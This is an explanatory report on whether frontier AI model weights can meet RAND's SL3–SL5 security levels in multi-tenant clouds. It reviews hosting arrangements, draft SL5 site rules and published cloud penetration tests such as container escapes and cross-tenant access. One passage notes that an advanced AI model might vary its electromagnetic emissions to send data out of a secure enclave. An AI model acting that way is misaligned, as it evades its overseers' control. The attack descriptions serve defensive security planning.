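# Can frontier AI model weights reach the highest security levels in shared commercial clouds?

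## What a shared cloud shares, and why weights are a special case

Cloud companies operate most of the data centers where developers train frontier AI models (the most capable of their time) and serve them to users. Some are hyperscalers, the largest general providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Others are neoclouds, newer firms that mainly rent out AI accelerators, the specialized chips that do a model's arithmetic. Both kinds keep their prices down by sharing buildings, networks, management software and staff among many customers. Each customer is a tenant, and a cloud that serves many tenants from shared equipment or systems is a multi-tenant cloud.

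Moving ordinary business data to a shared cloud often improves security as well as saving money. The research organization RAND (2024) observes that companies gain a range of protections simply by moving to modern platforms and cloud providers. Model weights are a harder case because of what a thief gets and who the thief may be.

### Weights and checkpoints

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's weights as the parameters that let it process inputs and generate outputs. Training adjusts these numbers, which are stored as very large matrices in very large files. During training, software periodically saves a copy of the current weights, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. A checkpoint usually also includes the training algorithm's own working values. A long run leaves many checkpoints behind, and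 one from late in the run is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. Not all copies stay in data centers. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), the co-lead of a cross-industry group that works on defenses against state attackers, noted that some weights were still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected that practice to shrink.

A thief needs only one copy of the weights to misuse a model. Rebuilding a frontier model takes data, know-how and a great deal of computing power; RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model takes only its architecture and enough computing power. The thief may be able to work out the architecture, the structure that the weights fill, from the weights. RAND put the cost of inference, the running of a trained model, at less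 than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). These are 2024 prices, and the largest models need a rack or more of expensive accelerators, but a state has those. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), says a weight file gives an adversary "immediate, deployable capability" with no further research.

A developer that serves a model from its own systems can monitor what users ask, refuse some requests and close accounts. A thief who has the weights escapes these controls and can retrain the model to remove its built-in refusals. Nobody can recall the stolen copy. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is weak evidence that none has happened, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the well-resourced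 state attacks they knew of had never become public. Models have leaked, however. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked permanently, and points to a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

The size of model weights helps the defender. A password fits on a slip of paper and a valuable research idea can leak in a conversation, but the weights of a frontier model run to terabytes. Sending one terabyte takes about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second and about three months at one megabit per second, during which somebody may notice. One reason RAND gives for concentrating on weights is that bulk theft is easier to monitor or prevent. RAND adds that most people who use a model never need to read the whole file, so a developer can keep it on a few guarded machines behind narrow interfaces. Compression can shrink this advantage.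 Thieves routinely compress data before sending it out, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) treats the compression ratio as one of the factors that decide whether an attempt succeeds.

Weights are also useful only while they are loaded in the memory of running accelerators, sometimes thousands at once, in a form the accelerators can compute with. This sets them apart from other large secrets, such as an archive that a company can keep locked in a vault.

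### One training job in a commercial region

A region is a group of data centers in one area that a provider runs as one unit and normally opens to all customers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides the computing side of an AI data center into four zones, for access, management, computing and data storage. The scheme fits any AI data center, whoever owns it. In a commercial region, a single training job uses all four zones and shares most of them with other customers' work.

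The job begins when an engineer or a script at the AI company requests several thousand accelerators through the same provider interface that every other customer in the region uses. The request goes to the control plane, the software that creates, configures, authorizes and deletes customers' machines, storage and networks. The control plane first checks who sent the request and whether the sender's permissions cover it. The AI company writes those permissions, but the provider enforces them through an identity system that all tenants share. An attacker who can forge an approval at this point does not need to break into a server.

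Scheduling comes next, usually in two layers. The provider's software picks the physical machines, balancing this customer against others who want the same hardware. The AI company then runs a scheduler within its allotment that assigns pieces of the training job to particular machines. Guo and Tomlinson name Slurm, which is common in supercomputing, and Kubernetes, which has spread with virtualized environments. One customer may have this second layer to itself, but customers in an ordinary region always share the provider's layer.

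The company can rent either virtual machines or whole physical servers. Virtual machines rely on a hypervisor, software that divides one physical server so that several tenants can share a processor without seeing each other's data. Renting the whole server, known as bare metal, leaves out the provider's hypervisor. Large training jobs tend to fill entire servers in either case, so another customer is unlikely to be on the same machine at the same time. But another customer may well have used the machine recently, and the provider can still access it through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer in each server. An operator can use this controller to turn the power on or off, replace the firmware or restart a machine whose main operating system has crashed. The provider reaches the controllers over a management network, which is separate from the network customers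 use and typically extends across many customers' machines.

The accelerators also need their own network, because training splits the work across many chips that must constantly exchange results. Chips within a rack communicate over links such as Nvidia's NVLink, and those in different racks communicate over InfiniBand or specially tuned Ethernet. These networks rely on remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write another's memory without going through the other's operating system. This makes them fast, but it also bypasses a point where security software ordinarily runs checks. Other tenants' clusters may connect to the same switches, depending on the contract, and the provider's engineers configure all the switches. Existing rules fit this equipment poorly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* advises operators to start from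 NIST's controls for high-impact systems and document where accelerator and management networks need additional controls.

Training jobs read data from storage and write checkpoints back to it. Guo and Tomlinson describe object storage as the backbone, a system that replaces files and folders with two basic operations, storing an object and retrieving it. Cloud providers generally run it as one huge service for all tenants and use access rules and encryption keys to keep their data apart, so a frontier checkpoint may be on the same disk as another tenant's data.

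The provider continuously monitors temperatures, error counts, traffic and log-ins, and combines the readings from many tenants' equipment in shared systems that its staff read. The AI company monitors its own software. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the scale and speed of these sites make it very difficult for anyone to log activity and detect anomalies in real time.

At this density, according to the same draft, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed machine can halt a run that has been going for weeks. The job then restarts from its last checkpoint on a spare machine, and a technician brings in a replacement part. The technicians, spares and diagnostic tools usually serve the whole building. These frequent failures are why there are so many checkpoints and why people must keep coming near the machines that hold the weights.

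Serving a finished model usually spreads its weights more widely than training does. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to disguise the layout of weights in accelerator memory, contrasts training on uniform, purpose-built, tightly controlled clusters with serving on rented accelerators, in shared data centers and across distant sites. During serving, the weights also stay the same through millions of requests, which gives an attacker a fixed target.

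### Five hosting arrangements

Providers sell separation by degrees, and the labels on their products vary. Five arrangements, lettered A to E, cover the range.

| Arrangement | What the AI company has to itself | What it still has in common with others |
|---|---|---|
| A. Shared server | Virtual machines | The physical server and its hypervisor, and everything listed under B |
| B. Dedicated server in an ordinary region | Whole physical servers, as bare metal or under the provider's hypervisor | Network switches, storage, and everything listed under C |
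| C. Dedicated cluster in a shared building | A block of servers with its own accelerator network, sometimes with its own storage | The building, and everything listed under D |
| D. Dedicated room or building run by a provider | The space, its entrances and the equipment inside | The provider's staff and, in most cases, its control plane and management network |
| E. Air-gapped site | The whole site and the systems that manage it, with no network connection to the outside world | Suppliers of hardware and software, and possibly the operator's personnel |

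The training job above would sit in B or C. The letters indicate how separate the equipment is, but separate equipment is not always under separate control. An AI company can move from A to D and pay for its own walls and guards, while the control plane that runs the public region still manages its servers. D would be much harder to break into physically than B, but the move might make little difference to an intruder who already controls the provider's management software.

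### The attackers, and the dispute over separation

How much separation is enough depends on the attacker, and RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, classify protection by the attacker it should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions. SL1 should stop an amateur with a few days and $1,000. SL2 should stop a capable professional with several weeks and $10,000, and SL3 should stop an insider or ten experienced professionals with months and $1 million. SL4 should stop a state-grade operation of about 100 people with a year, $10 million and a government's legal cover and access to communications; the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 of these a year. SL5 should stop the handful of operations that states give top priority, which have about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion and access that a state has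 built over decades.

RAND's interviewees largely agreed about the measures for SL1 and SL2 and disagreed about details at SL3. They disagreed about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5, the top security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

The answer depends on which kind of isolation the weights need. Logical isolation uses software, encryption and chip features to keep tenants apart on shared equipment. Physical separation gives the weights their own machines, cables and rooms, and at the extreme no outside connection. If logical isolation can withstand attacks by a state, then A, B or C could in principle reach the top levels, and frontier developers could stay in ordinary regions. Otherwise, they need D or E.

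Hopes for the logical side rest mostly on confidential computing, which runs code in a hardware-protected area designed to stop the machine's operator from reading its contents. RAND reports that its experts overwhelmingly agreed this was the strategic next step for weight security, though in mid-2024 they did not think it was ready for production. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work by importance. Confidential computing came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. These findings are good evidence that specialists want the technology built, but much weaker evidence that they would then leave the weights in a shared building.

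*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), covers the physical side most fully. It amounts to a version of E, with an air-gapped network that may join several sites over encrypted links. Within that network, systems may touch the weights directly only in Weight Enclaves, each confined to a single facility. The draft also requires accelerators that protect a model even if an attacker has compromised the host computer, so it combines hardware protection with physical isolation. It lists several gaps between today's commercial accelerators and what SL5 requires, including that manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. That gap matters in a shared data center, where people the AI company doesn't know can physically reach the machines.

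RAND points out that developers can isolate these models only so far, because the common uses need them online and highly available. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether inference could continue at all at SL5. The draft standard covers development, training and internal use. It predicts that, as AI systems take over more of AI research, a frontier model will produce more value inside the company than through outside customers. A developer that still sells access to the same model has to keep a copy of the weights where customers' requests can reach it.

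## What the published security levels require of a hosting site

An appendix to the 2024 RAND report that introduced the five levels lists the measures a developer would need at each one. The lists are cumulative, so SL4 includes everything from SL1 to SL3. Most measures deal with passwords, employees, code and monitoring. The few that deal with the hosting site are spread across several headings, and they range from allowing any standard cloud to requiring a network with no outside connection.

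### Ordinary clouds up to SL2, screened neighbors at SL3

At SL1, RAND expects developers to keep the weights mainly with standard cloud providers, in data centers with guards. At SL2, only authorized people may enter the data center, a condition RAND says a developer meets by using a standard provider. The developer itself must keep the weights off laptops, encrypt them with 256-bit keys and store those keys in a key management system. Neither level rules out shared servers, so even arrangement A qualifies.

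Restrictions on the cloud itself begin at SL3, where a developer that uses one should choose a network dedicated to sensitive data. RAND's example is "AWS GovCloud, not standard AWS". Amazon built GovCloud for US government agencies and for companies that handle regulated or sensitive data. Its many tenants share buildings, networks and management software much as customers do elsewhere in Amazon's cloud, so SL3 still allows other tenants but restricts who they are. This gives some protection against criminals, who would find it harder to rent a server in GovCloud than in a region open to almost anyone with a credit card. It gives less protection against a state, which could set up or buy a company that passes the screening.

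Under the other SL3 rule on sharing, a device that stores weights, or anything critical to their security such as encryption keys, must not also be used for less secure work or by other organizations. Renting bare metal meets this rule for the servers, but not for checkpoints in a region's shared storage or keys in a service with many customers. Read literally, SL3 requires dedicated storage and key hardware as well. The switches, the control plane and the building can remain shared.

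Two more SL3 entries are hard to reconcile with any cloud. The guards should work for the developer or a high-end security firm, not the building's owner, and no third-party service may have access to the weights. A GovCloud customer depends on Amazon for its guards, and its weights pass unencrypted through the memory of machines that Amazon manages, since RAND does not call for confidential computing until SL4. RAND named one provider as acceptable, so it cannot have meant to exclude them all. The ban presumably covers outside services that work with the weights, such as a monitoring vendor, and not the host. But RAND never says this explicitly, and a strict auditor could refuse any provider-run site at SL3.

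### A separate room at SL4

At SL4, the weights may exist only in what RAND calls protected setups. A protected setup is physically separate from the outside world except for connections that the developer specifically defines and manages. It can be as small as one server or as large as a whole data center, and a developer may have several. It can serve customers over the internet as long as special-purpose hardware controls the connection and limits how fast data can leave.

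RAND's next entry, on eavesdropping, rules out a bare-metal machine in an ordinary cloud region, even though a single server can count as a protected setup. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that a nearby receiver can sometimes turn back into data, an attack code-named TEMPEST. Devices that hold the weights must therefore not share a room with untrusted devices, be in view of a window, or sit near a thin wall with an untrusted space behind it. RAND concludes that a cloud service is not secure enough unless it provides at least a separate room for the developer's hardware. By the same reasoning, a wire-mesh cage in a hall full of other customers' machines, a common way to rent data center space, would fail.

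In mid-2024, RAND suspected that the SL4 setup was "not feasible with standard service from cloud providers" but thought a developer might get it through "a more boutique service". This was an informed guess, as RAND did not describe that service or cite any trial or response from a provider.

A provider offering such a service would have to give up much of how a cloud usually works. Third parties must never have access to the protected setup, which on a plain reading excludes the provider's technicians and its remote management tools. RAND also calls for source-code audits of all the hardware, and identifies network cards and accelerators as a particularly large gap. A developer with a suitable room could therefore still miss SL4 because of the chips in it.

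### Two routes to SL5

RAND offers developers two options at SL5. It expects them to use a completely isolated network for training and for research that needs direct access to the weights. Data may leave that network only rarely, in limited amounts and after several people have approved the transfer. For production, which includes serving customers, RAND proposes putting the whole model in a new kind of hardware security module. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, already keep their most important keys in such modules, tamper-resistant boxes that use a key on request but never release it. The new modules would answer requests and allow limited fine-tuning, but would have no way to output the weights.

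These modules would sit inside an SL4 protected setup. An SL4 setup may have outside connections, and a provider might be able to host one, so RAND's framework in principle allows a model to reach SL5 inside a connected data center run by a cloud company. Nobody could do this in 2024. RAND knew of no such device and listed basic questions about the design, such as whether many modules could synchronize weights during training and how to stop an attacker from reconstructing the weights from many answers. RAND's specification also mistakenly calls for the enclosure to meet "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, which has only four levels.

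Both routes also call for protection equivalent to the US government's standard for Top Secret intelligence in its most restricted compartments, but not for the government's formal approval. Armed guards would watch the site at all times, nobody would work on the system alone, and staff would inspect the devices on the isolated network, perhaps weekly, for drill holes and swapped cables. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that the full set of measures would probably require help from national security agencies.

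### The network and buildings of the draft SL5 Standard

The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which develops the isolated-network route, gives the fullest account of an SL5 site. Its design places Weight Enclaves inside a larger air-gapped network, the SL5 Network, which contains nothing the public can reach. Traffic between the network's data centers and offices passes through at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Training, inference, fine-tuning and some interpretability research take place in the enclaves because they need direct access to the weights.

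A researcher who wants to run new code on the weights would write it outside the enclave, since the draft bans interactive coding inside. The code is then tested and cryptographically signed, and the enclave's accelerators check the signature before running it. Results leave through a boundary with physically limited bandwidth. Experiments that an AI model devises on its own run outside the enclave, in confined environments on the wider SL5 Network, so that unreviewed code never runs next to the weights.

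Each enclave has to fit in one facility and may not connect directly to another enclave over a network. Anything too large for the bandwidth limit, such as a full copy of the weights, therefore has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across several sites infeasible. Their one example of a workaround, which they call speculative, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange updates once a day on drives carried between them. A developer that now trains a model across several of a provider's data centers would have to move the run into one facility or find another method.

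The building rules come largely from Intelligence Community Directive 705, which governs the rooms where US officials handle compartmented intelligence. All equipment on the SL5 Network must be in a Red Zone, an enclosure whose walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. Pipes, ducts and power cables must pass through the barrier without weakening it, which takes more work in a hall full of accelerators than in an office. People enter one at a time through a vestibule with two interlocking doors. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden.

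The draft is stricter than the usual rules for such rooms in at least one respect. Those rules require a protected distribution system, a hardened conduit with alarms, only for unencrypted traffic that leaves the secure perimeter, but the draft requires one for all Weight Enclave traffic, encrypted or not. Systems in the enclaves that process protected models also need shielded racks that weaken emissions by 100 decibels over a wide range of frequencies, which leaves one ten-billionth of the signal's power. According to the draft, the racks are needed because a state could extract information from the emissions and an advanced AI model might learn to vary them to send messages out.

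These requirements set no rule on who may own or run the site, including who owns the land, employs the guards or maintains the cooling. Thiergart and colleagues require the developer to keep an inventory of its suppliers and assess them, and they require vendors to have an escort inside a Red Zone. The draft mentions colocation providers, which rent out space, power and cooling to customers with their own equipment, only as participants in the task force behind it. The security chief of Fluidstack, a neocloud, is among the people thanked. The only passage on management systems shared by several customers is a general remark about telecommunications services, copied word for word from NIST's catalog of security controls.

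The draft does not require a separate building either. It allows Black Zones, areas with no network path to protected information, in the same facility as Red Zones. An appendix lists open questions, including whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that distributed Red Zones share. A cloud company could therefore put an SL5 site in a building that also houses other customers, at least under version 0.1. It could not manage that site from the control plane of its public region, because the site must be air-gapped. It would need a second set of management tools inside the Red Zone, with vetted people to run them.

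The finished standard is meant to build on Impact Level 6. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, a prototype list of the controls, describes this as the US Defense Department's standard for cloud providers that handle Secret information, which suggests that the draft's backers do not object to cloud companies as such. Secret is a lower classification than the Top Secret protection RAND wants at SL5, and the facility rules from Directive 705 make up part of the difference.

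Neither the draft nor RAND's 2024 report contains a working design for serving a model to outsiders at SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) offers one for sites built specifically to run trained models. The design divides the site into strictly separated parts joined by data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proof to check the protocols between the parts. RAND now says that developers can build such a site today with proven technologies, a large change from its verdict two years earlier. It also says that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND proposes detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its claim rests on the maturity of the parts,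 not on a site in operation.

This newer work favors purpose-built sites over the shared cloud. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides with a RAND co-author, compares the secure data center to a factory, with a custom design, fixed software, no networking and few people on site. Its lesson for security staff is that a general-purpose site with added controls "has limited upside". A cloud region is about as general-purpose as a data center can be, since its customers come and go and its software changes every week. The slides' conclusion about general-purpose sites is brief and comes from a design exercise, without measurements, but it is consistent with the direction of both SL5 designs.

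### The five arrangements against the levels

The table below covers only the site requirements. An arrangement that meets them would still need every other measure at its security level. "Stated" means that RAND or the draft standard gives the answer explicitly, and "inferred" means that the answer follows from applying their wording to the arrangement.

| Arrangement | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
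| A. Shared server | No (stated) | No (stated) | No (stated) |
| B. Dedicated server in an ordinary region | No (stated). Possible in a region like GovCloud, with dedicated storage and key hardware (inferred) | No, because other tenants' machines share the room (stated) | No (stated) |
| C. Dedicated cluster in a shared building | Possible if the cloud network serves only sensitive work and the storage is dedicated (inferred) | No, unless the cluster gets its own room and so becomes D (stated) | No (stated) |
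| D. Dedicated room or building run by a provider | Possible (inferred) | Possible as a "boutique service" (stated, as a suspicion), if the provider's staff and control plane stay out of the protected setup (inferred) | Training: no, while the provider's control plane connects to the site (inferred). Serving: possible only with tamperproof modules that had no known implementation in 2024 (inferred) |
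| E. Air-gapped site | Enough separation (inferred) | Enough separation (inferred) | Required for training (stated). Whether a provider may run it: not settled |

The reasons for ruling out A, B and C at the top levels are mostly explicit, and they concern the room that houses the machines. The answers for D, the arrangement a developer would choose if it wanted both SL4 and a cloud company to run its machines, are mostly inferred. Much of the answer for D depends on whether a provider's employees and software count as third parties, which RAND had little reason to settle in a report addressed to AI companies.

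### How firm the requirements are

RAND calls the lists for its security levels benchmarks for calibration, says they are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and leaves it to others to decide which models need which level. They come mainly from interviews with 32 experts (31 according to the report's conclusion). Fourteen of the 32 worked at frontier AI companies, six were national security officials and six were prominent figures in the security industry. Cloud and data center operators had no category of their own, though RAND thanks at least one person who has been security chief at Google Cloud. The interviews are therefore weak evidence for what cloud providers can and cannot offer.

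The method also left gaps. The experts scored 38 ways of attacking a developer from 1 to 5, based on how likely each class of attacker was to succeed in a single operation against an average technology company. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks. RAND then placed each defense at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. A score of 1 covers anything up to a 20 percent chance, so a level can omit the defense against an attack that works one time in six. RAND warns that repeated attempts raise the odds. If an attack has a 15 percent chance each time, ten independent attempts give about an 80 percent chance of at least one success. Success here means progress toward the weights, not the theft itself, and a well-defended developer would resist attacks better than an average company. Even so, top cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-grade operations a year.

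RAND's benchmarks are a compromise between experts who disagreed about the top levels, and their disagreement matters for hosting. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone. If they are right, dedicated machines in a region like GovCloud are enough, and the separate room and the air gap add cost without adding protection. Others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states, in which case even an air-gapped site would fail. RAND does not report how many experts held either view, or their reasons, so readers cannot weigh one view against the other.

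In RAND's report, the experts' scores varied relatively little on purely digital attacks, such as stolen passwords and software flaws. They varied widely on physical break-ins, tampering with suppliers, the recruitment of insiders, and side channels, which are leaks through by-products of computing such as electromagnetic emissions. Most of the case for separate premises depends on the risk of these other attacks. RAND gives emissions as its reason for the separate room at SL4, so its clearest statement against shared data centers relies on its assessment of side channels, which drew some of the widest differences. A separate room is also justified because strangers with a reason to be in a shared hall can touch the machines. The experts disagreed about physical access too, though RAND's list of real cases includes masked thieves who broke into a data center in Chicago.

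The experts also disagreed about which measures were worth their drawbacks. The most controversial ones at SL4 and SL5 were those that would most harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some thought a developer could never secure its weights without limiting access to a few dozen people at most, while others called that unnecessary or impossible. More of them agreed on which measures belonged on the lists than on which ones contributed most to security. This is awkward for a developer that cannot adopt every measure, because it leaves open whether the room matters more than, say, a better-designed interface to the weights.

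A later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gives the physical approach some support. It built a similar five-level scale for research ideas and concluded that protecting them from highly capable states could require isolated facilities, with some measures needing government support and years of preparation. The study is not a fully independent check, because the lead author of the weights report also co-wrote it. Isolation also does not rule out every attack. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* repeats the 2024 report's list of attacks, which includes digital access to air-gapped networks.

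The draft SL5 Standard is version 0.1, and Thiergart and colleagues expect it to change significantly. It covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed, though the draft notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. The developer's own chief security officer, or the site's manager, would certify that a Red Zone meets the rules, and the draft lists as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force's description of the project, says that current best practice at frontier AI organizations does not reach SL5.

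Official standards are at an earlier stage, and there is no official test yet for whether a cloud company's room meets SL4. At a workshop in July 2026, NIST (2026) heard separate talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft, an adaptation of Directive 705 for AI data centers, and a framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The draft analysis by Guo and Tomlinson appeared a few days later and was open for comment until September 25. The legal alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) links the draft to the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centers, but the draft's recommendations are basic and it does not sort sites into levels. The Foundation for American Innovation reviewed existing standards and found that they did not yet define weights and checkpoints as critical data.

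## Keeping customers apart on shared servers and networks

RAND's lists rule out shared servers from SL3 upward, mainly on the judgment of experts RAND interviewed. Published tests give more direct evidence, because researchers used cloud machines as ordinary customers and tried to reach other customers. The researchers had the most success at smaller providers with neglected systems. They achieved much less at the largest clouds, but still enough to worry a company that keeps its encryption keys there.

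### Containers and virtual machines

The cheapest way to put two customers on one server is to give each a container, a package of software that runs as if it were alone on the machine. All the containers on a server share the operating system kernel, the core program that controls memory and devices, and only this kernel keeps them apart. To break out of a container, an intruder needs one exploitable flaw in the kernel or in the privileged software that connects containers to accelerators. In *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, a guide from the industry research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) reported that new flaws of this kind emerged about every month, and strongly advised against relying on containers alone to separate customers on one server.

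Providers can also remain exposed to a flaw after a fix is released. In 2026, a team from the same firm escaped from containers at several providers through a flaw that Nvidia had fixed the year before (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026, *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*). A helper program with full control of the host had accepted settings from the customer's container. At these providers the container ran inside a virtual machine, so the testers gained control of that virtual machine but went no further.

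Some providers also rely on namespaces, which divide one Kubernetes cluster among several customers. Namespaces separate resource names and permissions, but they don't isolate containers running on the same machine. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, once separated its customers this way but has since given each its own cluster.

Virtual machines are a stronger barrier. Each has its own kernel, and the processor checks every memory address it uses against a translation table that the hypervisor controls, so a virtual machine normally cannot refer to memory outside its allotment. To get out, an intruder has to find a flaw in the hypervisor, the processor, or the software that imitates disks and network cards. Many clouds build on KVM, the hypervisor included in Linux. Smaller ones often pair it with QEMU, a large program that imitates the devices.

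When an AI company rents whole servers, no other customer uses them at the same time, so flaws in containers and hypervisors matter much less. But the company does inherit whatever the previous customer left in the server's firmware. Nanos and colleagues found that some providers passed machines from one customer to the next without setting them up again.

### Divided accelerators and the computers inside network cards

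Several customers can share one accelerator too. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a data center chip into as many as seven parts, each with its own processing units and share of memory. The chip and its driver enforce the division, so an attacker would need a flaw in one of them to get past it. The division matters little for frontier models, which fill many whole accelerators. A company that rents entire servers doesn't need it, but still relies on the provider to clear the accelerators' memory between customers.

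Network cards are a harder problem, and renting bare metal makes it worse. In many AI data centers, the card is a small computer called a data processing unit. Nvidia's version, BlueField, has its own processor, memory and copy of Linux. Providers use it to run the firewall and the rules that keep customers' networks apart, because software on the server's main processor should be unable to interfere with them there. In 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that only the most advanced operators did this, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. The others set the rules in their network switches.

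The card protects other customers only if the customer on the server cannot reach the card's computer. Nvidia's default setting lets whoever administers the server reach it. That suits a company with its own data center, where the administrator is an employee, but on a rented bare-metal server the administrator is the customer the card is supposed to contain. Nvidia offers a stricter mode that closes the connection. Nanos and colleagues checked only a handful of providers and still found the connection open on at least one host.

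Changes to the card can also outlast the customer who made them. The card keeps its software in its own storage, so wiping and reinstalling the server leaves it unchanged. A frontier developer that rented the machine next could be sending its traffic through a card that an earlier customer had altered. Providers can prevent this by reinstalling the card's software between customers. A customer in a virtual machine would normally have to get past the hypervisor before reaching the card, so a developer that chooses bare metal gives up that barrier and depends more on the card itself.

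### Partition keys on accelerator networks

Even customers with dedicated servers often share the switches that connect those servers. On Ethernet, a provider assigns each customer a virtual network. On InfiniBand, it uses partition keys, which are numbers that mark which group a machine belongs to. The network equipment discards traffic between groups, but partition keys don't encrypt anything. Other keys protect the network's controls, including a management key that stops a customer's machine from changing the settings of network devices.

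An attacker may not need to break any of these keys, because some providers never set them properly. Patel and colleagues blamed this partly on Nvidia, which had published little about the keys. In one of two cases that Nanos and colleagues describe, the provider had given the testers their own partition but left the default partition active. Using an ordinary diagnostic tool, the testers listed 532 machines and other endpoints, including other customers', and then stopped testing. The test appears to date from November 2025, and the provider said its engineers had corrected the keys by the end of that year.

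In the other case, the testers could see 80 machines on the network but could not exchange test messages among their own four. The provider said it had rushed to hand over the cluster before finishing its checks.

A list of machine names does not by itself give access to the machines' memory, which is protected by separate keys. But traffic on these networks bypasses the operating system's checks, so a mistake with the keys can do more harm than on an ordinary network. Dedicated servers do not reduce this risk. A dedicated cluster with its own switches (arrangement C) removes other customers from the network, although the provider still configures it.

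### What SemiAnalysis found at 25 providers

The survey by Nanos and colleagues is the broadest public test of these barriers. From April to July 2026, they examined 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth and others more lightly. They checked whether providers had fixed published flaws, some more than three years old, and configured their systems correctly. They invented no new attacks. They used commercial AI models to help with the work, with the usual safety restrictions in place.

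Some providers had left the management network open, which exposed metadata about other tenants' systems and activity. Others exposed it because they had not separated tenants on the ordinary network, or because their storage systems failed to enforce access rules.

One provider's monitoring system stored all customers' readings together and separated them only in the on-screen display. Testers could use the access token behind their own dashboard to retrieve every customer's readings. These covered how busy the accelerators were, project names, storage use and statistics on the models customers were serving. The customers included banks, telephone companies, AI research institutions and the national intelligence agency of a country with one of the ten largest economies. The provider fixed the fault within a week.

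In the most serious case, a provider had put its customers on one Kubernetes cluster with shared control software, against the software maker's advice. Much of the software was at least two years out of date, the rules against traffic between customers did not work, and the program that manages each server was reachable from the public internet. The testers saw three possible ways to run code in another customer's environment. They built one in an afternoon and demonstrated it between two tenants they controlled. Another customer on the cluster was a prominent company that sells access to open models, so an intruder could have read its users' prompts or changed the answers.

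SL2 is supposed to withstand several weeks of attack, far longer than the afternoon these testers took, though they had experience and a cluster to start from. At least one provider therefore fell well short of SL2, the second-lowest level. According to the survey, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all rent capacity in this market.

Nanos and colleagues told every provider about their findings. They report that, within the 90 days allowed, each provider either confirmed a fix in writing or made one that the testers checked. Some providers were slow or hostile at first, and the testers then informed those providers' customers and investors.

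Although the survey has "most" in its title, it describes cases without counting the providers that had each fault, so a reader cannot calculate how common each fault is. Most of the providers are unnamed, which makes the findings hard to check. However, the providers supplied many of these clusters in order to be rated, so the testers probably did not see them at their worst.

No one in the surveyed cases reached a frontier developer's weights. Nanos and colleagues say that frontier labs usually rent bare-metal clusters, require zero-trust security, and restrict what the provider's operators can do. Their summary mentions breakouts from both virtual machines and containers, but the cases they describe in detail involve containers.

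The faults were also known and fixable, and a provider could remove nearly all of them by installing updates promptly and giving each customer separate systems. The survey barely covers hyperscalers. Microsoft's Azure passed all four version checks in one comparison but ran an outdated accelerator driver in another environment, and the survey describes no way for one Azure customer to reach another's systems. The survey is good evidence against trusting an arbitrary neocloud's shared systems, but it doesn't show whether a state could break the isolation of a provider that does everything on SemiAnalysis's list.

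### Leaks through the processor

Processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting the work early. When a guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in its caches, the small, fast stores of recently used data. Another program can sometimes work out what those traces reveal by timing its own memory requests. Since 2018, academic researchers have published many such side channels, and chip makers and cloud companies have tended to block them one by one.

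L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), one of the first such flaws, could let a virtual machine on an older Intel chip read whatever was in its processor core's nearest cache, including other customers' data. A complete software fix would slow the machines badly, so cloud companies instead clear the cache at certain moments and use core scheduling, which stops two customers from using the same core at the same time. But the hypervisor still runs on the customer's core. *Rain* (Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues) showed that a customer could use a common programming pattern, harmless by itself, to make the hypervisor bring other data into the cache, and then read that data through L1TF. The combined attack is called L1TF Reloaded.

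The researchers tested the attack in the production clouds of Google and Amazon, with both companies' permission. To protect other customers, they reserved whole physical hosts and attacked only their own virtual machines. Both companies confirmed that shared hosts use the same hardware and software as the reserved ones.

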